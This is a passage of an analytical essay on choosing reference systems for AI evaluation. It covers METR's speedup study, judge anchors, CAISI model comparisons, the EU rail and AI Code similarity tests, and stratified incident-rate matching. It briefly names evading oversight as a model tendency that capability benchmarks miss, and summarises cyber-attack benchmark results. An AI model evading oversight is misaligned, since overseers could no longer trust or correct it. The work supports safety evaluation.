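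More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

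One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Leaving such tasks out of an experiment can make it underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose eight of a developer's ten tasks take 5 hours each by hand and 5% less with AI, while the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total time by almost half, from 80 hours to 42. If the developer holds back the two longest tasks, the measured saving is only 5%.

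The real bias in METR's results is probably smaller than that, because METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks are missing. Still, the missing developers are likely the heaviest users of AI, and their speedup may matter most for forecasts of AI research.

METR lists several possible redesigns. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with better pay, might persuade more people to follow the rules. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back tasks of their own, but would give a less natural picture of their work. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would reduce bias in which tasks are included but increase bias in who takes part and make an effect harder to detect. Finally, it could observe how people use AI, ask them better questions or test the agents directly, and none of these options needs a group working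 without AI.

If developers won't give up AI for $50 an hour, their realistic alternative to a new coding assistant is now the assistant they already have, rather than working without AI. A company choosing between the two assistants should compare them directly. Someone who wants to know how much AI in total has sped up software development still needs the no-AI baseline, however hard it has become to measure.

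### How strong a reference should be

When a test has no answer key, as with essays or advice, evaluators often show two responses to a judge, usually another language model, and ask which is better. Comparing every pair of systems takes a lot of work, because 22 models make 231 pairs. Popular benchmarks therefore compare each model with one shared reference, called an anchor, and rank the models by their results against it.

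Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They took 22 models and the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark, and had five judge models compare all 231 pairs on every prompt, which came to 866,250 judgments. Then they took each model in turn as the anchor, ranked the models using only the comparisons with that anchor, and checked the result against the ranking from all pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

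$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

*C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. Its tau of 0.957 means about 5 of the 231 pairs came out in the wrong order. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set, with a tau of 0.818 and about 21 pairs in the wrong order. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model, did almost as badly. Agreement plotted against the anchor's strength forms an upside-down U, and the other judges and a second set of prompts gave the same shape.

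An anchor that nearly always wins or nearly always loses gives little information on most prompts about how the other models rank. Suppose 20 models are each compared with an anchor on one prompt, and *k* of them beat it. If the judge records only wins and losses, the prompt separates *k*(20 − *k*) pairs of models. That is 100 pairs when ten models beat the anchor, but only 19 when one does, because the 19 losers can't be ordered. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so with o3 as the anchor, those prompts would separate no pairs.

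Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their results against the anchor differ. Averaged over all pairs, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor. The highest share was 61%, with o3 Mini, and the other 39% of comparisons still didn't help rank the models. To find the number of prompts a test needs, they divide the number of informative prompts required by the share of prompts that are informative. The requirements below are for an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

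| Informative prompts won by the better model | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts, o3 Mini as anchor | Total prompts, o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

With 750 prompts, either anchor is enough to detect a 60% to 40% advantage, but not to reliably detect one of 55% to 45%. A statistical test that also uses the size of each win reduces the number of prompts needed at average informativeness from 1,143 to 930, which is still more than the benchmark has.

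Evaluators usually put more effort into choosing the judge than the anchor. In this study, switching from the worst judge to the best raised agreement with human rankings by 0.18, while doing the same for the anchor raised it by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. But agreement with people was modest in every case. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, even the ranking from all pairs had a tau of only about 0.5 with the human ranking. A good anchor can approximate the judge's all-pairs ranking with fewer comparisons, but that ranking may still differ from the human one.

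The advice to pick a mediocre anchor applies to leaderboards, where the evaluator has to rank many systems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest avoiding the strongest and weakest models, checking the remaining candidates on a small sample, and reporting how informative the chosen anchor was. Ten prompts were enough to identify the poor anchors. With two or three models, they recommend comparing every pair, since this takes no more comparisons than judging each model against an outside anchor. If the question has a natural baseline, such as the existing method that a new one is meant to improve on, they recommend using that and drawing no conclusions about other pairs.

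The old version of the office assistant is a natural baseline for deciding whether to keep the new one. If judges prefer the new version's work 95% of the time, the company knows enough to decide, even though the old version is weak. But if the company also compares three rival assistants with the old version and each wins 95% of the time, it still can't tell which rival is best and would need a stronger anchor to find out. Whether an anchor is mediocre depends on the systems being compared, so a large jump in ability can turn a good anchor into one of the worst anchors.

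Evaluators can also use several anchors of different strengths. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) used six OpenAI models that scored between 14% and 82% on 50 questions to calculate the probability that a new model belonged in each gap between them. They placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, the most likely gap had a probability of at least 65%, but with 10 it fell below 50%. Evaluators have to measure the order of the anchors rather than infer it from release dates, because o3-mini-high came out after o1 and scored lower. If a new model were stronger than all six anchors, the method could not set an upper limit on its strength, so this method also needs new anchors after a big advance.

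### How another reference set changes the conclusion

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, includes enough results to try out different references. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. Its main results cover nine benchmarks and three US models, one of which has no score on one benchmark. Counting V4 Pro's results against each model gives three different impressions:

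| US reference | V4 Pro ahead | Level | V4 Pro behind | V4 Pro's odds of solving a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 1 | 8 | about 14 times lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 0 | 5 | about 3 times lower |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6 | 2 | 0 | about 1.3 times higher |

Some of the differences are only a point or two and could be noise. The odds come from CAISI's overall capability scale, where the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is within the margin of error. So V4 Pro is far behind, has mixed results or is about level, depending on which US model it is compared with.

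GPT-5.5 is the appropriate reference for measuring the US lead because it was the strongest of the three. For cost, CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model left after it excluded those that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. This comparison is useful for a buyer satisfied with V4 Pro's performance, and readers can check the choice of model because CAISI stated its selection rule. However, the conclusion depends on the price of a single product. MeriTalk reported that in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, earlier DeepSeek models cost 35% more on average than a comparable US model. The models on both sides had changed by 2026, so the two results don't show how much cheaper DeepSeek became.

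The estimated lag also depends on the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI found V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper was more modest. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the paper compares V4 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and puts V4 three to six months behind the best models. CAISI committed to its own suite before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick tests that made V4 Pro look bad, but it still had to choose how to weight them. V4 Pro was within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on the three maths benchmarks, but trailed by 33 to 39 points on the cyber, abstract reasoning and private software tests. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, and more weight on maths would have shortened the lag.

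Lambert (2026) objected to this kind of summary in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, shortly before CAISI published. He argued that treating the gap between open and closed models as a single distance hides which capabilities the models have. The reference set is also narrow, since all three US models in CAISI's main results come from OpenAI or Anthropic, as did the four it used in 2025. CAISI counts a US model as "frontier" only if it beats every earlier US model, so the eight-month figure compares one Chinese company with the best models from the whole US. That comparison suits a question about national leadership, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek compares with a typical US developer.

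One test result for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed both that it trailed the strongest US models and that it outperformed GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

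An official asking whether the US still leads would conclude from the 28.5 that it does, by a wide margin. Someone defending a small company's network should pay more attention to the 11, because attackers can download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The US figure comes from models with safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. For that defender, Kimi K3 clearly increases what attackers can use for free. A few days earlier, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) had reported that the model "all but erased" the US lead, based on a test of front-end coding in which Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

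The two institutes also ran ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. About two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark in its own assessment. Using that older score would have put Kimi K3's lead at almost 11 points instead of 8.

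## Testing whether a candidate qualifies as a reference

A comparison can show that one system is safer than another without showing that either is safe enough. In the invented tests of the office assistant, the new model with email and shared files caused 10 incidents per 1,000 long tasks, and the old model with the same tools caused 14. If 14 was never acceptable, having a lower rate is a weak reason to keep the release. An evaluator who argues that a new system's risk is acceptable because an older system's was needs good evidence that the older risk was acceptable and that the two systems are similar enough for the same conclusion to apply.

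EU rules contain two written tests for this, one for railways and one for advanced AI models. Neither covers office software.

### The rail test

The European Commission's rail Regulation, which also sets the criteria for a significant change, defines a "reference system" in Article 3(20) as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". A company can compare a new system with it to judge whether the new system's risks are acceptable.

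Besides comparing the new system with a reference, a company can justify a risk by following a recognised code of practice or by estimating the risk explicitly. The company chooses the method, and the independent assessor may not impose one. Comparison saves work because the company needn't estimate any risk that the reference system already covers, and it can limit its search for hazards to confirming that the reference is relevant and listing where the new system deviates from it.

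Annex I, point 2.4, sets four minimum conditions for a reference system:

- Use has already proven its safety level acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval today in the country where the company plans the change.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- It operates under similar operational conditions.
- It operates under similar environmental conditions.

The first condition requires a record of real use and a judgement that the record is good enough. The old office assistant has a record of 20 incidents in 10,000 tasks, but the company may never have decided whether that was acceptable. The condition also requires that the system would be approved today, so having passed under looser rules is not enough. If the company applied its new incident detection to the old logs and found 60 incidents instead of 20, it might not approve the old version again.

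The Regulation counts people as part of the system when comparing functions and interfaces, so the old assistant included the person who approved each step. The new one has no approver and more connections, and its operational conditions have also changed. A train's environment includes heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is the files, programs and people it deals with. A version that reads incoming email will receive text from strangers, some of whom may want to mislead it.

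The old version therefore can't be the reference for long unsupervised work. It may still be one for some hazards, since the Annex has the company ask whether a reference covers "one, several or all hazards". For example, it may serve for badly formatted tables, which are much the same hazard in both versions, but not for confidential files sent to the wrong client, where the hazard differs.

#### When the new system deviates

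If the new system deviates from the reference, the company can still compare them, but it has to show that the new system is at least as safe despite the deviation, using a second reference system, a code of practice or an explicit estimate. If it can't show this, it must use a code of practice or an explicit estimate to identify safety measures for the deviation, and then add them.

Suppose the office company looks for a second reference to cover email. It has an old program that sends invoices without anyone's approval, but that program takes each address from a database instead of choosing a recipient, so its function is too different. The company makes an estimate instead (the numbers here are invented). Its customers send 20,000 emails a quarter. When people sent them by hand, 1 in 10,000 went to the wrong client, or 2 a quarter. In tests, the new assistant misdirects 3 in 10,000, which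 would be 6 a quarter and worse than the reference. The company then makes the assistant hold every email to an outside address until a person approves it. If the approvers catch 80% of the mistakes, about 1.2 a quarter get through, so the new arrangement is at least as safe as sending by hand on this hazard.

The Regulation is stricter when a company wants to reuse a system's existing approval. Under Article 15(5), the company must show that the system will work under the *same* functional, operational and environmental conditions, and that the earlier assessment applied equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. By that standard, a developer's safety assessment of its model as a chatbot without email access wouldn't transfer to the office assistant.

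### The AI test

The second test is in Appendix 2 of the EU code of practice, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It applies to "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms from the most advanced models. The Code names four: cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control over a model; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model qualifies separately for each risk, so it can be a reference for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

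To treat a model as a "safe reference model", a developer has to establish that:

- the model was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received its Model Report;
- the developer has enough visibility into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risk is unacceptable.

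A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more conditions. First, after a full search for risks, the developer must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant lightweight benchmark of general and risk-specific abilities, though the developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

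Each comparison uses a single version of each model. A model with extra tools or weaker safeguards counts as a separate version, so a developer can't combine one version's low test scores with another's strong safeguards.

The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty about the reference model, the benchmark scores and the known differences, but it gives no figure. The margin should make noisy evidence count against the new model. Suppose a developer has decided that a gain of up to 2 points on a benchmark is harmless, and the two models score the same. If the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to 1.5 points, the new model passes. If it runs from −10 to 10, the new model could be far more capable than its score suggests, and the developer shouldn't claim that the models are similar.

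#### What the developer no longer has to do

| Duty | Normal rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Independent evaluators test the model for the risk, if the developer can find qualified ones | Not required |
| Outside access after release | Independent evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
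| Regular reporting | A new Model Report at least every six months for the developer's most capable models | Not required if the model is similar on every identified risk |
| Publication | A public summary of the Model Report where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer still has to write a Model Report and justify in it how both models meet their conditions. Appendix 2 also mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment but doesn't list them. METR's template for companies that want to follow the Code, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), interprets this as permission to run lighter evaluations that confirm the model stays within established bounds. It keeps full assessments for every risk on which the model isn't similar.

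If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped for the models that relied on the reference. The Code also counts the reference as a similar model, so a serious incident with it can require a new Model Report for every model that relied on it, within a "reasonable" time, even before the six months are up.

#### The office assistant under the AI test

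The new release would fail all three similarity conditions. Unlike the old version, it can send a confidential file while nobody is watching. Its scores are also higher, and the company has removed a safeguard.

Suppose the company makes a simpler change, keeping the old model, harness and tools and removing only the person who approves each step. The benchmark scores will be identical because the benchmarks never involved that person. The release should still fail, because mistakes that the approver used to stop now reach clients. The company would discover this by writing out how harm could happen and comparing safeguards, but not by adding more benchmark questions.

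Appendix 2 requires a developer to know the reference model's affordances, but leaves affordances out of its list of differences between the two models. METR's template fills this gap by adding differences in architecture and deployment. This fits the European Commission's preliminary view, in its guidance on AI agents, that autonomy and tool use are factors that can determine whether a model poses systemic risk.

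### Old models and chains of comparison

A model from after the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025) needs a full assessment before it can be a reference. Earlier models are exempt from this requirement, and the Code presumes that a developer has enough visibility into its own models. A developer can therefore use its own earlier model as a reference unless there are reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risk is unacceptable, even if nobody has shown that the risk is acceptable.

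The exception probably exists because no model could have completed the Code's assessment on the day the Code came out, which would have left developers without any references. It is still a weakness, because a model released the day before publication, with almost no record of use, could qualify. The rail test requires a reference to have been proven safe in use and to qualify for approval under today's rules, and such a model would meet neither requirement.

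The benchmark condition limits the harm, since a new model doesn't qualify if it scores materially higher than the old one. The Code's chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. A company's 2026 flagship would score well above its model on that list, so the exception now applies mainly to smaller and cheaper models.

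Safeguards also limit the comparison. METR notes that Anthropic, as a precaution, treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly having reached a threshold for biological risk and added protections. If Anthropic released a new model with the same biology scores but without those protections, Opus 4 might qualify as the reference, but the new model would fail the comparison because it lacks Opus 4's safeguards.

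A model that passed a shortened assessment because of its similarity to a reference can't serve as the next reference until it has completed the full assessment. The Code doesn't say this explicitly, but it follows from the requirement that a later reference has "completed" the full process and from the six-month rule, under which the skipped parts still have to be done. A developer could argue that a shortened assessment counts as complete for a similar model, but it would then be hard to explain what is left to complete under the six-month rule.

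In an invented example, a fully assessed model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark, and its developer treats gains of up to 2 points as minor. A second model scores 62% and skips a full assessment because it is similar enough to the first. A third scores 64%. If the developer could compare it with the second, it would also skip a full assessment, and after five such steps, a model scoring 70% would have had no full assessment. Appendix 2 requires the developer to compare the third model with the first, and the 4-point gap means it needs a full assessment. If it passes, it becomes a new reference at 64%. Capability can keep rising under this rule, but someone has to judge a model's risk itself, not just the latest increase, before it can become a reference.

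The rail test allows chains of comparison. Point 2.4 doesn't stop a system that was accepted by comparison from later becoming a reference, as a medical device in the US can, but the system first needs its own record of safe use. The Code doesn't require time in service, but it does require a full assessment, which a system accepted by comparison may not have had. An evaluator should ask for both a full assessment and time in service when both are available.

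If a developer justifies eight models by comparison with one reference and then finds a serious flaw in that reference, all eight lose their justification. The developer should therefore keep a list of which models rely on which reference.

### A competitor's closed model

Suppose the office company wants to use a rival's assistant as its reference. The assistant has been on sale for a year, works unsupervised for hours, and has access to email. It is a much better match in functions and operating conditions than the company's own old version.

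The company would struggle to get the information it needs to use the rival's assistant as a reference. Under the rail test, it would have to demonstrate that the assistant had proven acceptably safe in use. Thousands of satisfied customers don't establish that, because the rival holds the incident records and customers may not notice that a file went to the wrong person. Under the Code, a developer automatically has enough visibility into another company's model only if it has all the information it would need to assess that model in full, including the model's parameters. A developer comparing its model with another company's closed model therefore can't meet this condition automatically. It could try to show in some other way that it knows enough, but it would have to allow for a great deal of uncertainty about tendencies and safeguards it can't inspect.

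An open-weight model doesn't automatically qualify either. Anyone can download its weights, but a full assessment also needs information that may not come with them. In its template, METR asks for training details as well as weights.

The rival's model must also meet the first condition. If it came out after July 2025, it needs a full assessment and a Model Report that the AI Office has received. A developer that hasn't signed the Code may never have written a Model Report.

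The company can still use the rival's assistant as a comparator. But if the two assistants make equally many mistakes on the same tasks, the company has shown only that its assistant is no worse than the rival's.

The Code separately uses competitors' models to decide whether a developer must protect its own model against theft. The developer doesn't have to if anyone can already download a more capable model, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. This applies even if the downloadable model is unsafe, so the comparison can't show that the developer's model is safe to release.

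Some companies' safety policies also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company considers going ahead because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office, meeting with the Code's signatories in July 2026, said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A competitor's unsafe release may therefore sometimes affect a company's decision, but it doesn't make that competitor's model a safe reference.

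### Can light benchmarks show similarity?

A shorter route is easiest to justify when a developer makes a new model from an old one. A smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model is unlikely to have dangerous abilities that the original lacked, and a second round of outside testing would cost a lot and probably find little. Hugging Face welcomed the effort to avoid duplicate work on derived models in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft of the Code.

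In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The paper recommends starting with tests that take few resources, because a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to manage the real one. A model's success on the simplified task is much weaker evidence that it can do the real one. One of the paper's examples, HonestCyberEval, gives a model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that can't exploit the flaw even with this help probably isn't much of a threat, but one that can may still be unable to find flaws in a large program by itself.

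This matters for Appendix 2 because equal scores mean different things at different levels. If the reference and the new model both score 3% on HonestCyberEval, both have failed an easy version of the task, which is decent evidence that neither poses much cyber risk. If both score 97%, the test is saturated, and the new model could be far better than the reference at real attacks. Mougan and colleagues would then move to more demanding tests, such as realistic tasks with longer running times and more tools. Light benchmarks are therefore less reliable the closer a model is to the frontier, where a wrong claim of similarity would do the most harm.

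Sample size is another problem. When two models each answer *n* separate questions and both get a share *p* right, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When two models each score 60% on 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference between them is almost 10 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 4,600 questions. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the margin, but a short benchmark will rarely support a claim that the difference is negligible.

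The Code also requires the new model to score no higher on *all* the relevant benchmarks. Taken literally, this would fail almost every model, since even one only as capable as the reference has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher on all of ten independent benchmarks (ignoring ties). In practice, the outcome depends on what margin the developer treats as negligible, so the developer should set that margin before seeing the scores.

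The benchmarks in Appendix 2 measure capabilities, so they don't measure tendencies such as evading oversight. Adding safety benchmarks might not help much. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) describes a disconnect between what benchmarks measure and what EU rules require, and cites research finding that general ability often explained high scores on safety benchmarks.

Defenders of the Code can reply that it never relies on benchmarks alone. The developer must complete the search for risks first, compare scenarios, and consider differences in tendencies and safeguards. These checks can catch a change that leaves every benchmark score the same, such as removing the office assistant's approver. The developer must also run the light benchmarks to the Code's normal standards for model evaluations.

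This reply works well for changes the developer made on purpose, because the developer knows about them. It is weaker for changes that appeared during training, because the third similarity condition covers "known" differences, and a developer that tests less will know about fewer of them. A claim of similarity also removes the requirement for outside testers, who might have found the differences the developer missed. I think the similarity route is sound for a smaller or lightly modified version of an assessed model, but too weak for a newly trained model that happens to get the same scores. The developer of a newly trained model should at least run open-ended tests for new behaviour before claiming the exemption.

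How developers use the route in practice is unclear. No public example of a developer relying on Appendix 2 in 2026 has turned up, nor has any AI Office guidance on how to apply it. CADE's account of the July meeting doesn't list the route among the topics. The lack of public examples is only weak evidence that the route is rarely used, because a developer that uses Appendix 2 no longer has to publish a summary of its Model Report.

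### A checklist for a candidate reference

The checklist below combines the two tests and adapts them for systems that neither covers. An evaluator should complete it separately for each kind of harm.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the candidate a reference for? | One named harm and one named version of the candidate | Both |
| Has someone judged its risk acceptable? | A full assessment against a stated limit, and not just a comparison with an older system | AI test |
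| Has real use supported that judgement? | An incident record, with the amount and kind of use behind it | Rail test |
| Would it get approval today? | Old logs rescored under current rules, and any incidents since | Rail test; the AI test asks for less |
| Does the evaluator know enough about it? | The model, settings, safeguards and original test records | AI test |
| Do its functions and connections match the new system's? | A side-by-side list of tools and permissions | Rail test |
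| Do people use it in similar conditions? | Task length, supervision, users and data | Rail test |
| Can the new system cause the harm in a new way? | Scenarios written before anyone sees the scores | AI test |
| Is the new system more capable in ways that raise the risk? | Tests with room for higher scores, and a limit fixed in advance | AI test |
| Could any other difference raise the risk? | A comparison of behaviour and safeguards, including open-ended tests | AI test |

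The old office assistant nearly qualifies as a reference for short supervised tasks. These made up about 9,000 of the 10,000 tasks in its record, and a person still approves each step. After rescoring the old logs, the company has to decide what incident rate it would accept, and either keep email and shared files switched off during these tasks or assess those features separately.

The question about capability needs some judgement here, because the new model is much better at reconciling ledgers and a strict reading of Appendix 2 would count that against it. A limit on capability makes sense for risks that grow with capability, such as help with a cyberattack. For ordinary mistakes, a more capable assistant may well be safer, so the company should compare how often the two versions make the relevant mistake.

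If the candidate falls short only on functions or conditions, the evaluator can treat each mismatch as a deviation and justify it separately, as the rail rules allow. If nobody has shown that the candidate's own risk is acceptable, or the evaluator can't find out enough to tell, similarity to the candidate can't show that the new system is safe enough. The evaluator can still use the candidate to measure a difference between the two systems, but will need a separate argument for the new system's safety.

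## Matching comparators on exposure to similar conditions

To compare two systems fairly, an evaluator needs to either choose systems that have worked under similar conditions, as the rail rules require of a reference, or correct for the differences in conditions. Epidemiologists correct for age in this way when they compare death rates in towns with younger and older populations.

### The method

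The evaluator first chooses a unit of exposure, such as tasks, actions or hours, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the new version of the office assistant causes 20% fewer incidents per long task but takes 50% more actions to finish one. Its rate per action is then 47% lower (0.8 ÷ 1.5 = 0.53), although customers still have only 20% fewer incidents per task. Extra actions that achieve nothing would lower the rate per action further. Tasks are therefore the better unit for a customer who wants a job done, while actions may help an engineer find the cause of a failure.

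The evaluator then lists the conditions that affect failure. A condition distorts the comparison only if it changes the failure rate and occurs in a different proportion of each system's tasks. For the assistant, the list might include task length, supervision, tools, the sensitivity of the files and the clarity of the instructions.

The evaluator should record each condition as it stood before the system started work. If the company sorts tasks by how long the assistant took, a short task that goes wrong and takes hours will count as a long one. Its incident will then be counted under long tasks, making short tasks look safer than they are. Sorting tasks by the length expected from the request avoids this.

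The evaluator then divides the cases into strata, which are groups run under similar conditions. Five conditions with three levels each would make 243 strata, most with hardly any incidents, so it is better to start with the one or two conditions that matter most.

Before comparing anything, the evaluator checks that both systems have data in every stratum. If they do, the expected number of incidents is

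$$E = \sum_s n_s \times r_s$$

where *n* is the new system's exposure in stratum *s* and *r* is the reference system's incident rate there. *E* is the number of incidents the reference system would have had if it had done the new system's work at its own usual rates. Dividing the observed number by *E* gives a ratio, and a ratio above 1 means that the new system fails more often on similar work.

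### The office assistant's incident rate

The figures below are invented and describe a larger company than before. Both versions have the same tools, and both carry out long tasks without anyone approving the steps.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: tasks | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Old version: incidents | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Old version: incidents per 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 19 |
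| New version: tasks | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
| New version: incidents | 32 | 480 | 512 |
| New version: incidents per 100,000 | 8 | 80 | 51 |
| Expected incidents at the old rates | 40 | 600 | 640 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The overall incident rate rises to 2.7 times its old level, even though the new version has a lower rate on both kinds of task. The new version caused 512 incidents, 20% fewer than the 640 expected from the same work at the old version's rates. The shift towards long tasks alone would have added 450 incidents (640 − 190), but the new version's lower rates prevented 128, so the net increase was 322.

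Those 322 extra incidents still matter to the people affected, and the company helped cause them by offering long tasks that run without approval. The 0.80 figure is therefore right for choosing between the two versions for a given job, but not for deciding whether to allow long unsupervised tasks.

The ratio was the same for short and long tasks, which is convenient and unusual. Suppose instead the new version caused 20 incidents per 100,000 short tasks and 70 per 100,000 long ones. On its own mix of work, it would have 500 incidents against the 640 expected at the old version's rates, a ratio of 0.78. On the old version's mix, it would have 250 against 190, a ratio of 1.32. The new version's incident rate is twice as high on short tasks and 30% lower on long ones, so the overall result depends on which mix the evaluator uses. Publishing the rate for each stratum lets readers apply their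 own mix.

The expected count is also uncertain, because the 600 expected incidents on long tasks come from only 100 real ones, each counted six times. If incidents are independent, the 95% interval around the overall ratio of 0.80 runs from about 0.65 to 0.98. An evaluator who treated the expected count of 640 as exact would get a narrower interval, from 0.73 to 0.87.

### Tasks the old version never did

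Suppose customers also give the new version 10,000 week-long tasks, and it causes 50 incidents on them. The old version never did a week-long task, so it has no incident rate for such tasks.

The company could use the old version's incident rate on long tasks to estimate how many incidents it would have caused on week-long ones. At the same rate per task, the old version would have caused 10 incidents, and the new version would look five times worse. But if a long task takes 5 hours and a week-long one takes 40, the same rate *per hour* gives 80 expected incidents, and the new version would look almost 40% better. The old data can't show which assumption is right, and both could be wrong. For example, the rate per hour might rise late in a job as the harness drops the user's early instructions.

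Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, and no adjustment can fix it. A more elaborate statistical model would still have to extrapolate from shorter tasks, and adding a few new cases helps only if they include week-long work by the old model. To get the missing rate, the company could run the old model on some week-long tasks. It could also switch the comparator to its customers' staff and count how often they make the same mistakes on projects of that length.

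Failing that, it should report the 0.80 for short and long tasks only, and give the 50 incidents in 10,000 week-long tasks separately, without a comparison. It should also state that the 0.80 leaves out week-long tasks, which are 1% of the new version's tasks but account for 9% of its incidents.

### Driverless cars

Road-safety researchers have developed this kind of matching furthest, because US regulators require driverless-car companies to report crashes and some companies publish their mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), a study by Waymo employees, covers 7.14 million miles driven by the company's taxis without a human driver. The taxis had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 80% fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers. They had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, 55% fewer than the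 4.68 for human drivers.

Kusano and colleagues took their main human crash figures from the counties where Waymo operates and counted only passenger vehicles on surface streets, since the taxis didn't use freeways. They also had to account for differences in reporting. In the US, the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property, while Waymo has to report almost every contact. Correcting for this raised San Francisco's human injury-crash rate from 3.98 to 5.82 per million miles. The correction favours Waymo, so it helps that Kusano and colleagues also made the comparison without it. Police-reported crashes needed no correction, because the researchers could count just the Waymo crashes that had a police report.

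Minor crashes were much harder to match. One benchmark for San Francisco's human drivers, based on police data corrected for unreported crashes, was 10.49 total crashes per million miles. Another, based on ride-hailing cars fitted with recording equipment, was 64.9, about six times as high. Excluding contacts that changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph removed about half of Waymo's collisions. Kusano and colleagues called the results for minor crashes inconclusive. The office company's switch to automatic logging creates the same difficulty.

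*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. A good overall rate can hide one type of crash in which the cars do worse than people. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026; ADS stands for automated driving system) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

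Waymo's lower rate of insurance claims could come partly from its cars being newer than the average driver's, with features such as automatic braking. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, describes an insurance study by Di Lillo and colleagues that tested this over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general. Compared with recent human-driven cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap, although the injury percentages are rough because Waymo had only two injury claims.

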